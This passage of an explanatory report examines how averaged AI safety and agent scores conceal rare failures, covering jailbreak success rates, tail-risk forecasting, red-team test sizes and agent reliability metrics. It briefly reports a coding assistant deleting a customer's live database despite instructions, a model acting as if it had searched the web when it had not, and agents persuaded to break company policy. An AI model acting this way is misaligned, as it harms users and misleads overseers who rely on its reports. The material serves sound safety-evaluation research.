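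Anthropic had also changed the categories. It added one for controlled substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two categories on child sexual exploitation. If the overall rate gives each category equal weight, the split doubles the combined weight of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and the merger halves the weight of child sexual exploitation. If the rate pools all prompts, each category's weight depends only on how many prompts it has.

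| Headline number | What it combines | Failures it discounts |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate overall grade | All responses, with equal numbers per hazard | Those concentrated in one hazard or shared with the reference models |
| AILuminate Resilience Gap | Safety with and without attacks | Those that happen without an attack |
| QCRI's safety score | All responses | Those in categories with few prompts |
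| Mythos Preview harmless response rate | Single harmful requests | Those concentrated in one category |

The AILuminate grade and the Mythos Preview rate also leave out failures that emerge only over several turns of a conversation. Results in longer conversations can differ from results on single requests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

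Developers report some weak categories separately. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described some regressions in responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in child safety. It said changes to its chatbot's instructions had largely dealt with both. OpenAI also reports its main measure of unsafe output separately for higher-severity categories.

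### Whether real models change places

No published case seems to show two real models swapping ranks when an evaluator switches from a pooled attack or violation rate to a per-hazard one. The documented reversals have other causes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the ranking reversed when the judge changed, though the averaging stayed the same. Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

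Averaged over the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, Llama 2 had the lowest ASR, Qwen3 the next lowest and Vicuna the highest under all three judges. Under the language-model judge, Qwen3 had a higher ASR than Vicuna on only one attack, the science-fiction story. Qwen3's average would exceed Vicuna's only if that attack had more than 62% of the weight and the other seven shared the rest equally.

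In their results, the two models' ranking comes closest to reversing under another judge, a fine-tuned classifier. With this judge, Llama 2 had a lower average ASR than Qwen3 (15% versus 18%) but a higher ASR on each model's worst attack (60% versus 58%), a difference of one request out of 50.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found stable rankings. It used a method from educational testing that gives more weight to prompts that separate safer models from less safe ones. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.97 to 1.00 with those based on ordinary safety scores. But a prompt that separates models well may not concern a rare hazard, so this is only indirect evidence about per-hazard averages.

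Real models are uneven enough for a flip in ranking to be possible. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested 13 models against 20 types of attack on agents that use external tools. Average ASRs ranged from 33% to 55%, but every model had rates from 0% to 100% across the attack types. A weakness that all models share equally can't cause a flip, though. Identity injection succeeded every time, so giving it more weight would move every model's score toward 100% without changing their order.

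### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can also conceal what changed between two versions of the same system, or between two test conditions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates two quantities. If δᵢ is the change in the score on item i and there are N items, then:

net change = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / N

item movement = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / N

If one item improves by 0.20 and another gets worse by 0.20, the net change is zero and the item movement is 0.20. Reynolds calculated both measures for the 2026 experiment in which researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark tasks. Across 32 comparisons, the median absolute net change was 0.0068, while the median item movement was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The comparisons are not independent because they share items and related models.

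Neither quantity reveals a failure that stays the same. If a model gives dangerous answers to the same ten prompts before and after an update, both changes are zero for those prompts. An evaluator therefore needs the absolute failure rates as well as the changes.

Item-level comparisons need repeated trials because a model's answers vary between runs. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) ran each item 50 times per model and found 457 reliable changes among 2,700 comparisons between versions of commercial models. With one trial per item, the same statistical test confirmed none of them. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that comparing single answers missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. It also found that Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 overall but got worse at physics. These are capability results, but random variation also affects prompt-by-prompt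 comparisons of safety scores.

### Results by hazard or by first failure

Cisco (2026) proposes several measures that would make such failures easier to see. Organizations would publish attack success rate (ASR) by family of attack strategy for every model release, and would deploy a model only if it showed no regressions in the three most important procedures and content types. They would also manually review any model whose ASR differed by more than 15 percentage points between test regimes. Cisco argues that widely used benchmarks understate the risk from repeated attacks because they test only a single turn.

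*Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, reports pooled and per-source averages side by side and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at the individual sources. In the two-system example, system A's 11.6-point gap would prompt an evaluator to check its rare-hazard results. A small gap does not rule out weaknesses, however, because strengths in other groups can offset weaknesses in two small groups and leave the averages close.

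Results by hazard can also be misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, developers rarely match the difficulty of prompts across risk areas. A model may get easy prompts on adult content and much harder ones on hate, in which case a higher ASR on hate would partly reflect the harder prompts. This problem affects rankings of one model's hazards by ASR, but not comparisons of two models on the same hazard.

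*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of a successful attack instead of an average attack rate. The research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A model that does well against easy attacks still gets a low cost estimate if one cheap method works reliably.

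Another option is to stop the calculation at a serious failure. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the actions that language models recommend to operators of industrial plants. Each action must pass five checks in order: record integrity, evidence, hazard, the system's authority and physical consequences. An action that fails any check gets no overall score, so a correct diagnosis can't compensate for an unsafe recommendation. Advice to hold, verify or escalate can pass when the evidence is poor.

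Misra and colleagues recommend reporting the first failed check separately from the full list of failures, because one action can have several independent defects. The first failure shows where the action became unacceptable, but counting only first failures would understate problems that only later checks detect. Only actions that pass all five checks are ranked by usefulness. Unless the evaluator also reports the share that passed, averaging usefulness over those actions could put a system with 60 of 100 actions rejected ahead of one with five rejected.

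## Failures too rare for the test set to contain

Changing the weights in a score only helps with failures that the test contains. A per-lesion score can give a missed 100-voxel lesion a third of the weight because that lesion is in the reference image. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in a test of 1,000 prompts, every average of the results is perfect, whether the evaluator pools the prompts, groups them by hazard or weights them by severity. The chatbot may still give dangerous answers in real use, and the test can only put an upper bound on how often.

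### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all uses, and each of n test trials is an independent random draw from those uses. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator then finds the failure rate at which a clean test would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n trials of a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, which allows up to about 300,000 failures in 100 million uses.

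| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The rule is common in medicine, where a small trial may show no cases of a serious complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

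The true failure rate may be well below the bound, or even zero. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, so a clean test can't distinguish it from a model that never fails. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, notes that the bound assumes independent trials that represent actual use. Safety tests often violate both assumptions.

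### Trials that depend on one another

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in groups of m and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then:

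effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 prompts in groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 294, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1% instead of 0.3%. Kaur considers this only a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives a bound of about 0.6% here. If all 25 prompts in a group always had the same result, the test would amount to 40 trials and the bound would be 7%.

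Real failures do cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) tested small language models on about 100,000 variants of each of several school math problems. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from variants in which a certain fraction was 2/7. A test set without those variants would miss most of the errors, no matter how many other variants it included.

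Dependence matters for safeguards too. Suppose two filters each fail on at most 0.3% of prompts, and harm occurs only if both fail. If they fail independently, both fail on at most 0.0009% of prompts, or 900 in 100 million. *R-BED* advises against assuming independence without evidence. If the failures are dependent, the joint rate could be as high as 0.3%, because both filters might fail on exactly the same prompts.

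Published reports of zero failures often omit the information needed to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results from AI developers. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly in the rule of three. When a result is given as 0% with no denominator or rounding rule, readers can't tell whether there were no failures or the rate was rounded down.

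### Prompts that differ from real use

The bound also covers only the kinds of input that the evaluator sampled. Suppose the test gave a bound of 0.3%, but 1% of real use involves a kind of request that is missing from the test, and the model always fails on it. The failure rate could then be as high as about 1.3%, or 1.3 million failures in 100 million uses. Testing more prompts of the same kinds would lower the 0.3% bound but not the extra 1%.

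Kaur compared two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within the collections had an average text-similarity score of 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. Some of this difference is deliberate, since the collections imitate attackers. Kaur had no large sample of real attacks to compare them with.

The gap may be wider for agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a short description of a hypothetical dilemma has little in common with the emails, files and chat messages in which a working agent would have to recognize it.

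One remedy is to test a new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response. They compared the rate of each type of misbehavior in these responses with the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and concerned the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

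The simulation also looked less like an evaluation than traditional tests did. A language model asked to spot evaluations flagged at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at a rate close to that for real ones.

Even perfectly representative prompts can miss a failure that is rare enough. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it, but 100 million real conversations would include about ten such failures.

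### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Taking one response per query can miss failures, as it did with Llama 2. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports similar results for two newer models. When the researchers took one response to each of 313 harmful queries, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses per query, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

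Sampling that many responses takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

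An accurate probability of failure on one query may be a poor guide to the probability on a similar one. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for whichever of 25 ordinary rewordings was most likely to get a harmful answer.

Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random samples. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by changing the inputs instead of the model. Their method learns which inputs cause failures, samples those more often and corrects for the imbalance. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model calls than random sampling. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference of about 36,000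 errors in 100 million uses.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that red-teaming can find extreme failures but does not show how probable they are. They estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. For example, they find the worst 10% of responses, then search near the prompts that produced them for the worst 10% of that group, and so on. Three such stages reach a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers to artificial prompts, and caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

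### Forecasting the worst queries

These methods still need to produce some failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close each query comes to causing one, then extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set of queries, usually 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in real use.
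2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log(share) = aψ + b, where "share" is the share of test queries that score at least that high.
5. For n queries in real use, extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives a score of −(log n + b)/a, which the evaluator converts back to a probability.

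The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, those values follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is almost straight on this scale. In this invented example, the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Highest score | Elicitation probability | Source |
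|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

With one response per query, the 1,000-query test would probably show no failures. But the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce a failure about one time in five.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose probability of failure exceeds a chosen level, and the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure, because small chances add up over many queries as they do over repeated attempts.

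The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any responses. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

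The remaining errors can be huge. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Jones and colleagues' longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. They didn't test the six needed to go from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones. Their test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't apply when users start asking different kinds of questions.

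### Why forecasts fail, and training models to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyze what makes these forecasts wrong. For the highest score in real use, the error is approximately:

forecast − actual score = noise + curvature − effect of missing inputs

- Noise comes from the luck of the draw in the test set. With the settings that Jones and colleagues used, it makes forecasts slightly too high on average, and no amount of training can remove it.
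- Curvature is the error from fitting a straight line to scores that don't lie on one. If scores rise more slowly than the line, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low.
- Missing inputs make the forecast too low. If a rare and dangerous kind of query appears in real use but not in the test, the line describes only the safer kinds.

The third error is the most worrying for safety because nothing in the test reveals it. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains no such attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. They also prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two sources of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries.

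Forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. This training could also make a model more predictable by making it fail more often. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.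 Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score.

With that protection, training cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, so the typical error shrank by a factor of nearly eight. It also made the worst leaks far less likely. In a simulated world where an agent must avoid traps, training cut the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training for higher reward did. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the squared error 3.2-fold and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new prompt sets.

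The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the two main experiments used artificial tasks. Training also requires examples of the rare inputs, so it can help when a small test set happens to miss a known kind of attack. There is no evidence yet that it helps with attacks nobody has thought of.

### What a clean red-team test can prove

According to Kaur, a red-team test must meet three conditions to show that a model will be safe in use: it must be large enough, its prompts must represent real use, and its result must carry over to new versions of the same requests. A model that refuses a request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense fails the third condition.

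For the first condition, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the model has a high failure rate, p₁, or it has an acceptable one, p₀, which in these examples is half as high. The strength of a clean result is:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither rate, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the lower rate. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.07, so an evaluator who thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of the higher rate at 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

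Solving the formula for n gives the number of independent prompts that a clean test needs:

| What the clean test should achieve | p₁ = 1% | p₁ = 0.1% | p₁ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The third row applies to a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a test that finds no failures can't even halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

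A single failure can be weaker evidence about a model's failure rate than a clean test. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favors the lower rate, because the higher one predicts about five failures. But a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the behavior, and no number of clean trials can rule out that capability.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. A high attack success rate is not enough to make a clean result meaningful, because if the team also breaks 90% of acceptable models, its failure is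 no evidence either way. Kaur also counts a campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because attackers base each prompt on the previous answers.

Kaur then applied the formulas to eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. At an assumed failure rate of 1%, seven of the suites are large enough that a model would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. At 0.1%, none is large enough, and a model would have a 59% chance of finishing AdvBench without a failure. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference is also low, from 15% to 59% depending on the suite. The failure rates are assumptions, and one of the suites measures needless refusals, so the audit shows what tests of these sizes can detect but not how good each suite is.

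Kaur also found gaps in reporting. In nine public documents from AI developers, only one result gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. It came from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%.

### The mean, the maximum and the worst few percent

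If a test does contain bad results, the evaluator can choose how much a summary should depend on them. The mean weights every run equally, and the maximum depends only on the most harmful one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) falls between them. It is the average over the worst runs, and the evaluator chooses what share of all runs to include.

The table extends an example from *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Each system makes 100 runs, and each run scores 0 for a serious failure, 0.5 for a minor one or 1 for success, so the maximum harm corresponds to the lowest score.

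| System | Serious failures | Minor failures | Successes | Mean | Average of the worst 10% | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 14 | 85 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 16 | 84 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The average of the worst 10% of runs ranks all three systems by how many serious failures they had. The mean doesn't distinguish the three systems, and the worst run doesn't distinguish A from B.

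That advantage disappears when failures are rarer than the chosen share. Suppose a system fails completely in one run out of 1,000 and succeeds in the rest. The worst 5% is 50 runs, and 49 of them are successes, so their average score is 0.98. Bourigault and colleagues prove that in such cases CVaR is only the mean on a different scale, so both rank systems in the same order. To make the failure stand out, the evaluator would have to average over a share close to 0.1%.

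Measuring a smaller share of the worst runs requires more data. The error bound in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) depends on the share multiplied by the number of runs, so the worst 1% of 10,000 runs gives about as much information as 100 runs would give about a mean. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that simple sampling throws away all the runs outside the chosen share. If evaluators can restart a system from any point, they can concentrate on the steps that most affect the worst results. In simple simulated environments, Bourigault and colleagues used this method to reach the same accuracy with a quarter to half as many steps as complete runs required.

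The maximum, or worst observed result, takes the most data to estimate and is the hardest to compare between tests. Adding runs can only leave it unchanged or make it worse, so a system tested 10,000 times may look more dangerous than an identical one tested 100 times. An evaluator needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

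## Agent and capability scores that average away harm and unreliability

The most common score for an AI agent is mean task success, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. All failures count the same, so an agent that completes 90 of 100 tasks scores 90% whether its ten failures are reports in the wrong format or deleted databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions that forbade it.

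Mean success also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. One agent may always fail on the same tenth of the tasks, while another fails at random on a tenth of its attempts at every task. A user could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second one does.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have to show that a system behaves consistently and that its failures stay within limits. They defined twelve metrics in four groups:

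| Group | Metrics | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
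| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the violations are |

The study tests 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

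The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also tested the agents with five rewordings of the instructions, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with renamed fields and different data formats. Each agent rated its own confidence when it finished, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The study's overall reliability score, which weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

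That overall score is also an average, and its parts did not all improve. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. Most models already handled faulty tools and changed formats well, so those two metrics had little room to rise. Rewording the instructions still hurt some models much more than others.

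Outcome consistency stayed low throughout. Although Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero wherever the developer allowed it, agents still solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The study used only two benchmarks, which cover few of the jobs that agents do. It also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results.

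### Success once and success every time

Two measures of repeated runs make this inconsistency visible. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, much like an attack success rate that counts requests with at least one successful attempt. Pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. With eight runs, the two measures are far apart:

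| Success rate per run | At least one of eight runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time looks almost perfect on pass@k and unreliable on pass^k. Pass@k is the right measure when something can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with a mathematical proof that a program can verify. Pass^k is more relevant for a customer service agent, because success with one customer doesn't help the next.

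As with repeated attacks, the average success rate alone doesn't determine either measure. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 90% on both.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task, so pass^6 (the share of tasks where all six runs succeed) would be about 33%, and pass@6 (the share where at least one succeeds) about 67%. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the two figures would be 1.6% and 98.4%.

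The Princeton study's outcome consistency metric uses the same kind of data. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the metric averages these scores over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, the metric is only useful alongside accuracy.

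Five runs per task also make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency. But five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and chance sometimes makes the split more lopsided, so the agent would score 0.20 on average.

### How frequency and severity trade off

The safety metrics do distinguish a minor slip from a serious one. The language model judge rates each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation, and the harm severity score is one minus the average weight of the tasks with one, so higher is better for both. The safety score combines them:

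safety score = 1 − violation rate × mean severity of violations

Very different agents can get the same score:

| Tasks with a violation, out of 100 | Compliance | Harm severity score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 high | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 medium | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 low | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 1 high and 9 low | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The first three agents tie because the weights make one grave violation equal to four mild ones. If a grave violation exposes customers' data and a mild one is a badly sorted list, few companies would consider one exposure only as bad as four badly sorted lists. With a weight of 0.01 for mild violations, the third agent would score 0.9996 and the first would still score 0.99. As with harm-based weights in driving, the ranking depends on someone's estimate of how much worse one failure is than another.

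The harm severity score is misleading on its own because it averages only over tasks with violations. The agent in the last row commits the same grave violation as the one in the first row, plus nine mild ones, yet it scores 0.68 instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that these scores were generally high, meaning that most violations were low to moderate in severity. A high average can still include some grave violations among many trivial ones, so the counts at each severity level matter more.

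The study does report violation counts for τ-bench. The judge checked for unauthorized changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks, and customers who persuaded the agent to break company policy. The most recent leading models committed far fewer violations than earlier ones, and high-severity violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation in every model.

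The test is too small to show how rare the worst violations are. Finding no grave violations in 26 independent tasks would only rule out rates above about 11%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. Running the same 26 tasks five times helps less than adding new ones would. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

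They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because they regard violations as "inherently a tail phenomenon", which an average would obscure. Suppose safety were a fourth, equally weighted part of the score. An agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would lose 0.01 on safety and 0.0025 overall, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would offset that loss.

Rabanser and colleagues instead impose a hard constraint that the safety metrics must not deteriorate, so better results elsewhere can't offset a decline. But the choice of metric matters. An update that replaced four mild violations with one grave one would leave the safety score at 0.99. The harm severity score would fall from 0.75 to 0, but it would also fall if an agent in the last row of the table stopped committing its nine mild violations, even though that would be an improvement. A limit on the number of grave violations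 would block the first change and allow the second.

### The task length that a model completes half the time

Capability scores can hide unreliability as well. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR calculates the horizon in three steps:

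1. It times professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs the model on every task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success at each task length.
3. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon would still be expected to fail about half the time on 27-hour tasks.

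The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the whole logistic curve. With t as the task length in minutes:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 137)^0.815)

Extending this curve to higher reliability gives the last three rows of the table:

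| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Extended curve |
| 98% | 70 seconds | Extended curve |
| 99% | 29 seconds | Extended curve |

The extended figures show how steeply the horizon can fall, but they aren't measurements. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon with its current tasks, according to a note on the limitations of time horizons by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026). That would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is consistent with the rule of three. Flawed tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

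The 80% horizon is a less reliable measure than the 50% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks.

In a separate analysis of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) expects errors in the human times to have a similar effect, making 80% horizons too short and the most capable models' 50% horizons too long. One estimate is that correcting for this would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though this is very uncertain. Part of the gap between the two horizons may therefore come from the method.

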